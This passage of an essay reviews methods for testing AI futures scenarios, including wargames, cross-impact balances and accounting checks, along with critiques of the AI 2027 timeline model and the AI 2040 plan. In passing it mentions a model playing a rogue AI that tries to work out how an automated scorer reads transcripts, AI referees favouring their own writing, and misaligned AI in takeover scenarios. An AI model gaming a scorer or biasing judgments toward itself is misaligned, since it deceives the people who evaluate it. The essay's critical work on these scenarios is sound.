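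The experiment also doesn't show how far a whole game would drift. Because the moves were scripted, a player whose plan failed in the second month carried on in the third as if it had worked. Real players would have changed their plans, so a single reversed ruling could have had much larger effects, or the players might have found another way to the same result. It would also be unfair to conclude that AI referees are less reliable than human ones. Human facilitators might do worse, but few have ever ruled on the same 378 actions twice.

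### Language models as players

Language models can also play wargames in place of people. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth et al., 2024) compared 214 national security experts with language models in a fictional crisis between America and China. The models' overall responses broadly resembled the experts', but the models differed in many individual choices and could be more aggressive. Two other results matter for anyone who wants to replace human players with models. When the models simulated a discussion between team members, the dialogue showed what the paper calls "farcical harmony". Telling the models that the players were pacifists, or aggressive sociopaths, also made no significant difference to the models' choices.

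Those models are several generations old, and current ones may be much better at playing a role. The comparison still shows what models would have to reproduce to replace human players. RAND's players argued about whether to encourage civilians to smash dangerous robots. Some saw this as civil defence, while others feared people would destroy machines the country needed. They never settled it, and a scenario writer can learn more from that argument than from a unanimous vote. If the simulated officials always agree, the game loses its main advantage over an author working alone.

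George Mason University's *Playing the Adversary* (2026) describes a more specialised use of AI, the NATO Arctic AI Wargame, which was designed to test whether an AI could imitate an adversary well enough to help with crisis planning. Human experts who can play an adversary are scarce and expensive, and each brings personal biases. A model is available at any hour and can play the same crisis a thousand times. But a thousand runs of one model mostly give a more precise picture of that model's habits, without removing its biases, and a planner who mistakes the number of runs for the amount of evidence will be too confident. With a state adversary, planners can at least compare the AI's moves with the state's past behaviour, but they have no such record for a superintelligence.

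For a scenario set in the next year or two, there is a good argument for having a language model play the rogue AI, because the model is the same kind of thing as the character. It might do things a human player probably wouldn't, such as spend a whole game trying to work out how an automated scorer reads transcripts. But a model told that it is playing a rogue AI may imitate the many rogue AIs in its training data, such as HAL. To learn how it behaves when it isn't acting, the organisers would have to give it a task without telling it that the game is about AI takeover, which is closer to a safety test than to a wargame.

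The AI Futures Project hopes that millions of people will eventually play its online version, with language models taking the other parts. At that scale the referee would probably have to be an AI too, and it might favour players like itself. Epstein cites earlier research which found that language models tend to prefer their own writing, and that this preference is stronger in models that are better at recognising it. Epstein's experiment avoided this problem by using scripted moves. An online game would need some other safeguard, such as a referee from a different developer. Otherwise, a model's success as the rogue AI might reflect the referee's bias towards its writing.

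## What do consistency checks catch?

A wargame needs a group of people, and its results depend on the referee. A writer working alone can look for some of the same errors by checking whether all the parts of a scenario can be true together. This consistency check can be as simple as a question the writer asks after every paragraph or as elaborate as a computer search through millions of combinations.

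### What happens next?

*Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, an October 2025 blog post from the AI Futures Project, describes the simplest check. Someone proposing a policy writes a plausible story in which the policy helps, and repeatedly asks what happens next and whether the world is in equilibrium. The world is in equilibrium, in this sense, when every actor has already done whatever best serves its interests, given what the others are doing and the limits it faces. If a company in the story could double its profits by breaking a treaty but doesn't, the writer has to explain why.

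The post borrows an example from the essayist Gwern, who asks people who want to beat China to artificial general intelligence, "Then what?" Suppose America gets there first and China starts a crash programme that will catch up in a year. America could spend that year hacking Chinese laboratories, bombing them, selling China a licence, or doing nothing and enjoying the growth, but someone who argues only for winning the race never has to choose among these options.

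The team caught its own error this way while writing the scenario that became AI 2040. It wanted the United States and China to agree to a pause before either had an AI that could code better than any human. But a robust agreement would be much harder if neither side could check that the other was keeping it, and much of the technology for checking didn't exist. So the team added an "Operation Warp Speed for Verification", named after the American crash programme for Covid vaccines, earlier in the story. The discovery also changed the team's priorities for real policy.

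The pause in the first draft depended on equipment nobody had built, and people could have argued for years about whether pauses are a good idea without noticing this. The repair assumes that a crash programme will deliver the equipment in time. Such a programme can fail or finish late, so the story now needs to include how long the equipment takes to develop.

The same questions would have exposed a gap in AI 2027's slowdown ending. Most voters want a halt to AI, but the ending mentions no presidential candidate who offers one.

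A reader of the post objected that real leaders often ignore their incentives, citing Donald Trump's tariffs and America's incoherent export controls. The reader thought that if Xi Jinping insulted Trump over AI on television, American policy would change enormously even though American interests would stay the same. The AI Futures Project replied that it doesn't claim the world is in equilibrium. Needing a major actor to behave against its incentives counts against a plan, but the plan's author can answer by giving a reason to expect that behaviour.

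This reply works better for plans than for forecasts, because a forecast has to include the mistakes people will make, while a plan shouldn't rely on them. A writer who considered only the agents' interests would have cut the Hugging Face break-in as unmotivated, because the agents were largely trying to learn about a check that OpenAI wasn't running. It makes more sense to ask what each actor believes as well as what it wants. The consistency check is least useful for the AI, the most important character, because the writer must first decide what its goals are.

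Another reader suggested asking who has the authority to act. An author who writes a scenario in which governments pause AI is assuming, perhaps without noticing, that somebody has the power to order the pause and that others will comply.

The team admits four drawbacks. Readers may argue over details that don't matter, because it's hard to show in a story which parts are uncertain or essential. Busy officials can read a list of principles faster than a story. Writing a scenario can also make its author more confident while parts of it are still confused. The team thinks the biggest risk is becoming too attached to one scenario and choosing policies that would fail in others. In Tetlock's experiments, experts came away thinking every outcome more likely, which is a reason to take the last two drawbacks seriously.

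Passing the test also proves fairly little. The team compares a scenario to the blueprint a construction firm submits with its bid. The client should insist on seeing one, but shouldn't hire the firm just because it submitted one.

### Striking out the impossible

Morphological analysis begins with all the futures the analyst can describe, whereas asking what happens next tests one story at a time. The analyst chooses the factors that matter, lists the possible states of each, and rules out every pair of states that can't occur together. Several people seem to have invented versions of this method independently around 1970, according to lecture slides by Wolfgang Weimer-Jehle, a scenario researcher at the University of Stuttgart.

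The Centre for Future Generations (CFG) used this method to build its AI scenarios. It began with 25 factors and cut them to nine, including whether AI can make the whole process of AI research at least three times as fast and whether one developer is at least a year ahead of its competitors. CFG treated each factor as true or false, which gives 2⁹, or 512, combinations.

CFG then lists four exclusions, made for different reasons. One is a world with no international agreement in which one developer has a clear lead and America has only a narrow lead over China. If the leading developer is American, this is a contradiction, because a company can't be both more and less than a year ahead of its Chinese rival. Another is an arms race between the two governments when AI can't automate AI research, which CFG ruled out because it thought they wouldn't treat AI as urgent enough. That is only a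 judgement, and it may be wrong. In the late 1950s many Americans wanted more missiles because they believed in a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union that turned out not to exist.

CFG excluded the remaining futures because it thought they were less relevant. It left out futures in which powerful AI models are free to download and nobody misuses them on a large scale, which it considered possible but less useful to policymakers. It also thought that controlling very capable AI would be a less critical problem in worlds where AI can't automate research. A reader of the finished scenarios can't tell whether a future is missing because CFG thought it was impossible or because CFG thought it was less relevant.

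Because CFG published its method, outsiders can check it, and the write-up contains two mistakes. The list of factors defines a narrow American lead as less than a year, but the explanation of the exclusion defines it as at least a year, which would remove the contradiction. The code for the exclusion about downloadable models removes the futures in which safeguards fail, which CFG wanted to keep. Both mistakes are probably only in the write-up, since one of the finished stories is about that kind of misuse. But a program given the wrong code would delete the wrong futures, and readers of the results wouldn't see them.

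If those four exclusions were the only ones, 210 of the 512 combinations remained. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG) grouped similar ones together and chose those it thought policymakers most needed to see, so much of the selection was a matter of judgement. The resulting report, *The future of AI*, has five scenarios with two endings each. CFG had expected an arms race to end in open conflict, until some reviewers suggested that the two sides might settle into a long standoff. It then wrote both endings.

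A factor that isn't in the table can't vary. CFG dropped 16 factors, including public backlash, job losses and the belief that AIs are conscious, because it saw them mainly as causes or effects of other things. That is a sensible way to keep a table small, and the stories do mention protests. But AI scenarios often neglect these subjects, and nothing in the table prompts an author to think about them.

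Larger tables need a computer. Convergence Analysis, a research group, describes a study with 14 factors and 47 states, which make 15,116,544 combinations, in which Kilian and colleagues asked experts for forecasts on each factor. They then used a program to find four scenarios that captured clusters in the answers. Convergence Analysis notes that the scenarios are only as accurate as the experts' forecasts.

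### Adding up the influences

Striking out pairs treats influence as all or nothing. Most things in a scenario only make other things somewhat more or less likely, and several weak influences can add up to a strong one. Weimer-Jehle's method of cross-impact balances, which he published in 2006, does this addition. Weimer-Jehle, Vögele and colleagues (2020), in *Socio-technical energy scenarios*, say that analysts typically use 10 to 20 factors with two to four states each. The method has four steps:

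1. Score how strongly each state promotes or hinders each state of every other factor, from −3 to +3. The scores can come from experts or from published research.
2. Pick a scenario to test, with one state for each factor.
3. For each factor, add up the scores that each of its states receives from the states chosen for the other factors.
4. Call the scenario consistent if, for every factor, the chosen state has the highest total or ties for it.

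In this invented example, AI progress is either fast or slow, the world's defences against hacking and disease either become stronger or stay unchanged, and the best AI belongs either to many companies or to one. The table shows how much each state pushes towards fast progress, stronger defences and many companies. The opposite state gets the same score with the sign reversed, so +2 for stronger defences means −2 for unchanged ones.

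| Chosen state | Push towards fast progress | Push towards stronger defences | Push towards many companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast progress | – | +2 | −1 |
| Slow progress | – | −1 | +1 |
| Stronger defences | +1 | – | +2 |
| Unchanged defences | −1 | – | −1 |
| Many companies | 0 | +1 | – |
| One company | +2 | −1 | – |

The +2 in the first row reflects Buterin's argument that fast progress gives defenders better tools. The −1 in the last row reflects the fact that fewer defenders may have those tools when one company owns the best AI.

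Now test a scenario with fast progress, unchanged defences and one company.

- **AI progress:** fast gets −1 from the unchanged defences and +2 from the single company, a total of +1. Slow gets −1, so fast progress passes.
- **Companies:** many gets −1 from fast progress and −1 from the unchanged defences, a total of −2. One gets +2 and passes.
- **Defences:** stronger gets +2 from fast progress and −1 from the single company, a total of +1. Unchanged gets −1, so the scenario has the wrong state and fails.

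The combination of fast progress, unchanged defences and many companies instead of one fails on all three factors. Only two of the eight combinations pass, and both have many companies. One also has fast progress and stronger defences. The other has slow progress and unchanged defences, and passes only because of ties. In *CIB Analysis*, a step-by-step guide that uses an imaginary country called Somewhereland, 10 of 486 combinations pass.

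The failed scenario resembles the race ending of AI 2027. Kokotajlo's answer to the objection is that the −1 in the last row should be −3 if the company's AI is misaligned and neglects the defences that would work. Stronger defences then total −1, unchanged defences total +1, and the scenario passes. The method can't establish which score is right, but it narrows the disagreement to a single number. With many companies, the scenario fails whatever that number is, so it matters a great deal that AI 2027 doesn't explain why OpenBrain's rivals disappear.

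A combination that fails the check may still occur for a while. The Cascade Institute's *Cross-Impact Balance Analysis (CIB)* describes combinations that pass as equilibria, in which each part supports the others. A combination that fails is out of balance, so part of it should eventually change, but the totals don't show when. Fast progress with unchanged defences might last eighteen months, which is longer than the whole takeoff in AI 2027. A writer can keep this combination as a temporary phase by explaining why the defences take that long to improve.

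### The climate panel's missing future

The best evidence that cross-impact balances can find real faults comes from climate research. In 2000 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) published four storylines about how the world might develop, from which six modelling teams produced 40 scenarios of greenhouse gas emissions. The IPCC called all 40 equally valid, and other researchers used them widely.

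In *Improving environmental change research with systematic techniques for qualitative scenarios*, Schweizer and Kriegler (2012) tested the IPCC's storylines with cross-impact balances and found that their consistency varied widely. They also found that the set underrepresented futures in which the world develops by burning very large amounts of carbon.

Schweizer had run an earlier version of the test for a doctoral thesis. In the *Link Foundation 2008-2010 Energy Fellowship Report*, Schweizer explains that some of the panel's scenarios described self-reinforcing trends, while others described unstable periods of transition. She concluded that the scenarios weren't equally plausible as descriptions of the long term.

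The finding about missing futures is the more solid of the two. The high-carbon futures were perfectly consistent, and this result held up well when Schweizer changed the scores. The scenarios with the lowest emissions became much more consistent when Schweizer gave global environmental policy more influence over energy systems, so their original result depended heavily on the input scores.

Schweizer writes that the study also anticipated observations that global emissions were tracking the IPCC's highest rates. This wasn't a successful forecast, because the papers cited for those observations came out between 2006 and 2008 and Schweizer finished the thesis in 2010. Emissions growth then slowed in the 2010s, and many climate researchers now think the most coal-heavy futures are unlikely. The IPCC was still wrong to omit such a future, because it was consistent and would have done so much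 damage that planners in 2000 needed to consider it. The method can't measure how likely such a future is.

Kemp-Benedict (*Telling better stories*, 2012) reviewed the technique and thought it should be useful for the next round of climate scenarios. Schweizer blames gaps like this one on visions of the future that "too closely resembled the trends of today", which is another case of imagining too little change.

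### Do the numbers add up?

Arithmetic alone can reveal some contradictions. An accounting check tests whether the quantities in a story obey rules such as that every sale has a buyer and that when somebody spends a dollar, somebody else receives it.

The AI Futures Project applies a consistency check to the idea that governments should retrain people who lose their jobs to AI, as they did after earlier waves of automation. If AI can do all knowledge work, displaced workers have to find manual jobs or jobs in which customers want a human. The team asks whether there are enough of those jobs, and how soon automated researchers will solve robotics so that robots can take the manual jobs too.

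Suppose a country has 100 million workers, 40 million of them at desks. AI takes over all the desk work within three years, and everyone who loses a job retrains and finds another. The other 60 million jobs must then grow to 100 million, or by about 19% a year. If robots also take 10 million manual jobs in that time, the remaining 50 million must double.

An economist could answer that the number of jobs isn't fixed, because cheap desk work makes people richer and they can hire more gardeners and carers. Earlier waves of automation support that answer, and it is consistent with the arithmetic, which only shows how much hiring the story needs and how fast it must happen. The writer still has to explain who does the hiring and what the jobs pay.

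Stories about an AI-driven economic collapse need a similar check on spending. Imagine an economy, without trade or taxes, that sells 100 units of output a year and pays out 60 in wages and 40 in profits. If AI halves the wage bill and sales stay at 100, profits must rise to 70. Those profits come from sales, so it would be inconsistent to write that workers have stopped shopping and nobody else is buying more. The owners might spend their extra 30 on data centres, so that shops close while builders prosper. If they leave the money idle instead, sales fall and profits fall too. Workers could suffer badly either way, but a government would need different policies for each case.

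AI 2040 gives readers enough figures to try this themselves. Its citizen's dividend rises 64-fold, from $25,000 per person in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035. Governments cap growth at one doubling a year, so the economy can grow at most fourfold in those two years, and the dividend's share of it must grow at least 16-fold. That share can't exceed 100% in 2035, so it must have been at most a sixteenth in 2033. Output per person in 2033 must therefore have been at least $400,000, more than four times the American figure today.

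Growth as fast as AI 2040's might barely achieve this, but the dividend would use up everything the country produced in 2035, leaving nothing for building new factories. If the dividend took only half, output per person in 2033 would have to be $800,000, which is hard to reach when growth only gets to about 85% a year by 2032–33. The two figures could still be consistent if America is growing faster than the cap, the government pays the dividend partly out of accumulated wealth, or the figures use different prices. The check doesn't prove an error, but it raises a specific question for the authors.

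The same arithmetic reveals a small mismatch in the work of the Centre for Future Generations (CFG). For its Plateau scenario, CFG assumes that the largest training run grows by a factor of at most 2.5 a year. But in CFG's story, a company begins a run in early 2027 with five times the computing power of any public model, including those of mid-2026. Both can be true only if somebody had already trained a model much larger than the public ones and kept it private. The plot doesn't depend on this, because a smaller run could also disappoint investors.

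### A program that writes scenarios

Morphological analysis and cross-impact balances both describe an end state, but somebody still has to write the story of how the world gets there. In *Polyscene*, Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi (2026) present a program that also finds the story. They built it partly because scenario workshops suffer from the biases of the experts who run them. Experts favour futures that feel familiar and stick too closely to the first assumption they meet. There is only mixed evidence that scenario planning corrects these biases, although it is meant to. Workshops also have time for only three to five stories, and they can't be repeated whenever conditions change.

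Abdelwahed and colleagues also don't trust language models to write the scenarios. They say the models' stories read smoothly but are often inconsistent. They cite a 2024 paper for this, so current models may do better. Readers may miss the contradictions because a smooth story already seems likely.

In Polyscene, the analyst lists the events that could happen, what each one requires, what it changes, and what every actor wants. The program searches for chains of events up to a chosen length and returns one story for each different ending. It throws out any chain that breaks a rule at any point. One rule, in an example based on the 1973 oil crisis, is that an embargo can't continue after the cartel behind it splits up. The program also throws out an action unless it helps the actor who takes it, prepares for something that will help that actor, or responds to another actor. This turns the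 AI Futures Project's question about incentives into a rule a computer can apply.

Abdelwahed and colleagues tried the program on six countries as they stood on 1 January 2021, allowing up to five events. It produced eight stories that together put five of the 15 possible pairs of countries at war. By January 2026, three of those five pairs had fought: Russia and Ukraine, Iran and Israel, and Iran and the United States. None of the other ten pairs had fought.

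This result is good but less impressive than it looks, because only seven pairs were rated as tense or hostile in the program's news data at the start, and all five of its wars came from those seven. Picking five of the seven at random would include all three real wars two times in seven. The researchers offer the comparison as an illustration, not a standalone test.

Some of the stories reach the right ending through strange events. In the one that ends with Russia attacking Ukraine, Ukraine first asks Iran for support and then threatens Russia. In the real war, Iran supplied Russia with drones. The story is consistent with every rule in the model, but the model doesn't contain enough about Iran to make the story believable.

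The program also can't use an event that nobody has put into the model. During the Panama Canal drought, the shipping company Maersk moved some cargo across Panama by rail in 2024, but the model had no railway, so no story could include one. The program missed factory shutdowns because of the limit of five events. In January 2024 Tesla, Volvo and other manufacturers stopped work at European factories because ships were avoiding the Red Sea, but in the model it takes more than five events to stop a factory.

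Abdelwahed and colleagues acknowledge that the stories reflect all the analyst's choices. Automation therefore moves expert bias from the workshop into the list of events and rules. The bias is easier to criticise there, because others can read the list, change a rule and rerun the program.

### An assumption that every part shares

Consistency checks compare the parts of a scenario with one another, so they can't find a false assumption that all the parts share. In AI 2040, for example, the chip inspections, the pauses and the placement of data centres within a rival's reach all assume that nobody can build a dangerous AI without a very large number of chips. If researchers found a way to build one with a few thousand, the inspectors would be watching the wrong buildings and all three safeguards could fail together. The scenario would still be consistent, and it could even pass the incentives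 test, because countries that believed cheating was impossible would have little reason to try.

A table of factors might not help either. If everyone who draws it up assumes that chips are necessary, nobody will list that assumption as one that could be false.

Comparing scenarios from different groups is a weaker safeguard than it seems, because the groups talk to one another. CFG consulted Kokotajlo and Lifland, among other experts, and took some of its upper limits on computing power from AI 2027. If AI 2027 is wrong about computing power, CFG's scenarios may be wrong in the same way, so agreement between them is weak evidence that either is right.

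A check can even protect a false assumption by removing the futures that contradict it. CFG's table excludes an arms race over AI that can't automate AI research. If governments would race over AI that is merely good at hacking or guiding weapons, the table wrongly excludes a future that policymakers should prepare for.

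## What have red teams and outside critics caught?

A consistency check can't find an assumption that every part of a scenario shares, but a reader who doesn't share it may. That is the reason for red-teaming. As part of its own red-teaming, the AI 2027 team held about 25 tabletop exercises and, before publication, took comments from more than 100 people. Yet two months after the scenario came out, *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models* reported serious errors in the model behind its dates. titotal, the physicist who had examined diamond nanobots, did the work in spare time.

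The earlier review may still have been useful, since outsiders can't see the mistakes that reviewers caught and had fixed before publication. But the number of reviewers is weak evidence of how closely any of them read. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, recalls reading "a little piece of it in draft", although the AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* points out that Marcus had received the whole website. Even people who open the code can miss problems. *The practical value of flawed models*, a reply to titotal, describes its writer's earlier attempt to use the simulation. The writer distrusted one of the growth curves enough to set its probability to about zero, but didn't notice how strange the curve was and missed several other problems.

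### The model behind the date

The model forecasts when a leading company will have a superhuman coder. One version extends the trend in AI's time horizon, starting from 15 minutes in April 2025 with a doubling time of 4.5 months. The forecasters gave about a 40% chance to a "superexponential" curve, where each doubling takes 10% less time than the last.

titotal worked out what that implies. The doublings take 4.5 months, then 4.05, then 3.645 and so on, and however many of them one adds up, the total never passes 4.5 ÷ 0.1, or 45 months. Infinitely many doublings fit into those 45 months, so the time horizon becomes infinite by early 2029. The starting point makes no difference, since an AI that could manage only a nanosecond of work in 2025 would reach infinity on the same day. A Reddit user tried the full model with a starting horizon of 15 nanoseconds. Its median date for a superhuman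 coder moved out to 2035, but its single most likely date was still the middle of 2026.

The arithmetic is right, but it doesn't settle whether the curve is wrong. The AI Futures Project answers that a time horizon measures AI against people, so an AI that beats people at tasks of every length has an infinite horizon by definition. It adds that only a faster-than-exponential curve can reach infinity in a finite time. That is a fair defence of an infinite horizon, but it gives no reason to think that each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, rather than 2%. The team admitted that its original argument was underdeveloped and withdrew one part of it after titotal showed that it supported the opposite conclusion. The team then decided that it should have given such curves more weight.

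titotal also drew six curves that arguably fit the same few data points, given a plausible excuse for ignoring some of them. They put the superhuman coder anywhere from less than a year away to never. The team liked this section and said it would have been at home on its own blog.

The clearest error was in the model's formula for how much AI speeds up AI research. The model starts with research at 1.1 times its normal speed and raises this to about 8.5 times by the time the superhuman coder arrives. When titotal ran the formula backwards to 2022, the multiplier fell to around 0.6, which would mean AI was slowing research down at that point. The formula also implied that AI had made research about two-thirds faster since 2022, whereas one of the forecasters estimated a speedup of 3–30% in the same write-up.

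Lifland had intended the formula to work on the gain above normal speed, which goes from 0.1 to 7.5, but the code applied it to the whole multiplier. Halfway through the simulation, the intended method gives 1.87 times normal speed, but the code gave 3.06, so the simulated AI sped up its own development much too early. Fixing this bug alone made the median date nine months later. The team also dealt with other problems raised by titotal and a second critic, Peter Johnson, and made a few small improvements of its own. With all these changes, Lifland's median moved from August 2027 to November 2029, and the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. The team paid each critic $500. Lifland and Kokotajlo had first replied to titotal that the critique wouldn't move their overall median significantly, but they later edited the reply to say that it might.

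Fixing the bug changed the model's date by more than two years, but the plot of AI 2027 doesn't depend on the date. The team first chose 2027 because of Kokotajlo's own median and some rough reasoning, not because of the model, which it developed alongside the story. The bug therefore does less damage to the story than it seems to, but the model also gave the story less support than many readers probably thought.

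The model's other version had a similar weakness. Its write-up describes fitting a curve to scores on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning problems, to estimate when AI will match the best human. titotal found that the simulation never used this curve and instead used a range of dates entered by each forecaster. One forecaster's most likely date was in mid to late 2025, before the curve's 80% range began in early 2026. titotal first called the write-up a falsehood, but apologised after learning that a table in it listed the forecasters' dates. The team replied that the curve had informed those dates. It also clarified the text and dropped RE-Bench from its next model.

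### The faulty graph

AI 2027 also included a graph of time horizons rising towards March 2027. Its caption said that each doubling gets 15% easier, but the model used 10%. The graph showed Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 30 minutes instead of 15, and it left out GPT-2 and GPT-3, which would have made the fit look worse. More importantly, the model hadn't produced the curve. Lifland told titotal that the curve was only meant to give a rough sense of the forecast.

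When OpenAI released new models, Alexander and Kokotajlo posted graphs of this kind and said the results seemed to support the prediction. Kokotajlo added that it was "way too early to call". Long after titotal's critique, the team found that it had also drawn the curve wrongly. The code had made each doubling of the *logarithm* of the horizon 15% easier, instead of each doubling of the horizon itself.

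The team apologised but thinks titotal exaggerates the importance of the mistake. It argues that its curve rose faster in 2025 than the model's central path, so the new results would have looked even better beside the real model. The team is right about the direction of the evidence. Still, people who saw a new result land on the curve thought they were watching a forecast come true, but the model had never made that forecast.

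In *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, Zvi Mowshowitz jokes that the way to get criticism this thoughtful is to post the wrong answer, at length, on the internet. There is some truth in this, because the AI 2027 team had published its code, which let titotal run it backwards and prove that something was wrong. A critic who had only the story could have said little more than that 2027 seemed too soon.

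### Paid criticism of AI 2040

Criticism of the AI 2040 drafts is easier to trace. Richard Ngo worked part-time for the AI Futures Project for about a year, mostly criticizing the scenario. The team accepted some of Ngo's suggestions and rejected others. It then invited Ngo to publish the remaining criticisms in an essay when AI 2040 came out, and didn't review the essay beforehand.

Ngo's main complaint is that AI 2040 is an "optimistic forecast" rather than a forecast or a set of recommendations. The text doesn't make clear whether the handover to AIs in 2040 is the best outcome the team can imagine, the most realistic good outcome, or the one that seemed easiest to persuade people to accept. Ngo wants a far slower handover, because ordinary people couldn't understand and consent to it in the two years the story allows between alignment becoming a science and the AIs taking charge. Ngo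 also doubts that anyone, even people who want AI to go faster, wants the "five centuries in five years" of progress that the story describes. By presenting such speed as the hopeful case, the team may make slower and better outcomes look politically impossible.

*Introducing Plan A* follows the rule that only America chooses unusually well. This lets readers separate hope from forecast in the president's offer to China, but not in decisions the two countries make together, such as the handover.

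The team has partly conceded this. In *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, the team says it wishes it had better separated description from recommendation, and mentions a supplement on the plan's assumptions that tries to do this. But it thinks the problem is inherent in the format and that other ways of recommending AI policy are worse, because they let people avoid saying anything definite about the future.

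Ngo also advised the team to delete every date after the deal, since the pace from then on should depend on how research goes and what citizens vote for. The team kept the dates and put one in the title. Mowshowitz defends this in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, predicting that critics of an undated plan would have complained first about the missing dates. A better reason to keep them is that without dates, nobody could have checked whether the economy grows fast enough to pay the citizen's dividend. The team could have met both needs by counting years from the signing of the deal, which would preserve the arithmetic without fixing 2040 as the year to hand over power.

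Ngo doubts that AI's power will rise as sharply as the plan expects, and also objects to its treatment of China. AI 2040 assumes that the United States and China will race unless something stops them. Ngo expects AI to cause serious trouble inside each country well before superintelligence. Republicans fear that technology companies will censor them, Democrats fear the power of people like Elon Musk, and the Chinese Communist Party fears losing control of its population. Frightened leaders might slow down for domestic reasons, as the United States often put its own quarrels ahead of competition with the Soviet Union. Ngo worries that treating a race as the default could help to cause one. Mowshowitz replies that a scenario that ignored the distrust between the two countries would look unrealistic in Washington. Both may be right, since a scenario that assumes a race could persuade officials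 and still make a race more likely.

### What if the deal breaks down?

Tom Davidson raised a different problem while AI 2040 was still in draft, in Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*. The plan pauses software progress in about 2030 but lets computing power grow about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project itself estimates that ten times the computing power makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. At that rate, if the deal collapsed in 2033, the explosion would run 25 times faster than without the build-up, and a year's worth of progress would take two weeks. If it collapsed in 2040, the explosion would run about 600 times faster, and the same progress would take less than a day.

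The team knew about this danger, and its answer is that each country can destroy the other's data centres. Forethought compares this with nuclear deterrence, where each side holds back because it fears retaliation. The plan needs China to be willing to bomb America's data centres if America cheats, but fear of retaliation would discourage China from doing so. By 2040 the plan gives China 20% of the world's computing power and America 35%. If both lost their data centres and fell back on chips in storage, China would have only a tenth as much as America. Each country would also have to destroy the other's chip factories and robots, which by then make up most of the economy, and a president who hadn't negotiated the deal might refuse.

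Davidson tentatively prefers to freeze the number of chips and let software improve slowly. If that proved dangerous, governments could still switch to adding chips, whereas persuading anyone to scrap chips they already had would be very hard.

A reader of the LessWrong copy of *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* objected to the speeds it assumes. The reader argued that more chips won't shorten an experiment that takes a week to give a result, so fitting a year of progress into a day would require getting round nearly every such delay immediately. Critics can evidently make the error of unconstrained magic too. But Davidson's argument doesn't need a speedup by a factor of 600, since a factor of 25 is enough if two governments take a month to agree that somebody has cheated.

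1a3orn, a pseudonymous blogger, thinks the deal in AI 2040 is incomplete. The scenario explains in detail how the US and China could wreck each other's computing power, but not how they would settle a disagreement before it came to that. In 2031, a Chinese company makes progress on AI that keeps learning while it works. American regulators want to ban the technique and Chinese regulators don't, so the two presidents talk. "They bargain and threaten. They yell at each other." Then China gives way. 1a3orn points out that countries sign agreements largely to avoid settling disputes this way. Nuclear deterrence also relies on radar that can detect a missile launch, but under this deal a panel of experts who often disagree would have to decide whether somebody's AI research had become dangerous.

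1a3orn also objects that China might never feel it needs a deal, since it was only about eight months behind in AI and was ahead in batteries, robots and electricity. 1a3orn's other objection is that the plan would let governments read most of what people ask AIs to do. Its guarantee that nobody stores users' queries covers at most 100,000 chips' worth of computing power, one millionth of the eventual 100 billion.

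One of the plan's authors replied in the comments that the AI Futures Project had argued internally about how much structure to give the treaty and would gladly adopt a better procedure if someone proposed one. The author added that America would have more reason to want a deal if China caught up, and that the plan would still work with much more private computing. The author also thought surveillance would be worse under most of the alternatives. Accepting more private computing is a real concession on privacy, but the gap in the treaty's procedure remains, and an official in Beijing would probably ask about it at the first meeting.

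Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that two countries can fear the same disaster and still disagree about who keeps the lead, who inspects whose military sites and who gets the gains. A scenario that assumes they agree can't test whether they would.

### A like-minded community

Séb Krier's first complaint about AI 2040 applies to scenarios in general. He says they fix certain assumptions, so anyone discussing the story has to argue within them. He thinks it isn't very hard to design a scenario that quietly favours a particular outcome, and that the detail makes it seem more coherent than it is. He adds that the people who write and assess these stories are extremely alike and judge their record on politics selectively.

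*Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* says that designing a coherent scenario is very hard. The team often wrote down an idea it liked, found that it clashed with another part of the plan, and had to give one of them up. This is a good reply to the charge that a writer can make a scenario show anything, but the writer still decides which of the clashing ideas to keep, and a group of similar people will tend to keep the same one.

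The team replies to Krier's charge of sameness that its proposals are original, and asks where else anyone has seriously proposed making all AI research public. This doesn't answer him, because people who share basic assumptions can still have original ideas. Better evidence against the charge is that Ngo, Davidson and 1a3orn disagree with much of the plan. But all three write for much the same readers as the team, which praises their criticism as constructive while accusing Krier of misrepresentation. One commenter counted 16 quotations from Krier under the heading "False Representations" and thought some were ordinary disagreements.

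Other projects have the same difficulty. CFG recruited an independent group of experts to review its scenarios, but it also exchanged comments in an informal network of scenario writers. Vitalik Buterin, who was not part of the AI 2027 project, noticed that its published scenario left out progress by anyone except the leading AI.

Krier is an outsider too, though one employed by a company that the plan would restrict, as he jokes himself.

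The table sorts these criticisms by the failure they come closest to and the strength of the evidence.

| Criticism | Nearest failure | Grade of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| titotal: run backwards, the model has AI slowing research down | None (a coding error) | Self-contradiction |
| titotal: the graph doesn't match the model | None (an error of presentation) | Self-contradiction |
| titotal: the time horizon becomes infinite whatever its starting point | Unconstrained magic | Implausibility |
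| Vitalik: the rest of the world stands still | Too little change | Implausibility, plus a missing step |
| Ngo: forecast and recommendation are mixed | None (a fault of format) | Conceded in part |
| Ngo: domestic politics would interrupt the race | Too little change | Implausibility |
| Forethought: the deal has to outlast the leaders who want it | Too little change | Implausibility, argued partly from the plan's own figures |
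| 1a3orn: regulators reach wise decisions by no stated procedure | Unconstrained magic | Implausibility, plus a missing step |
| 1a3orn: China may not need a deal | Too little change | Implausibility, until events settle it |
| Krier: the format hides shared assumptions | Could be any of the three | Implausibility |

Only two criticisms, both titotal's, reach the top grade, and neither is about a failure of imagination. The critics who did find such failures mostly had to rely on judgement, because an imagined event such as a treaty can't be projected back to 2022 and checked against what happened.

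### The failure that critics rarely raise

*Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* lists the ten most common objections to AI 2040 after disbelief in superintelligence itself. Critics said that America would never carry out the plan, that China would never carry it out, that it is too fast or too slow, that it is authoritarian, and that its economic forecasts are too optimistic. None of the ten objections is that the AIs' motives are too human. Krier's doubts about "drives" come closest, and they were seventh on a list of nine.

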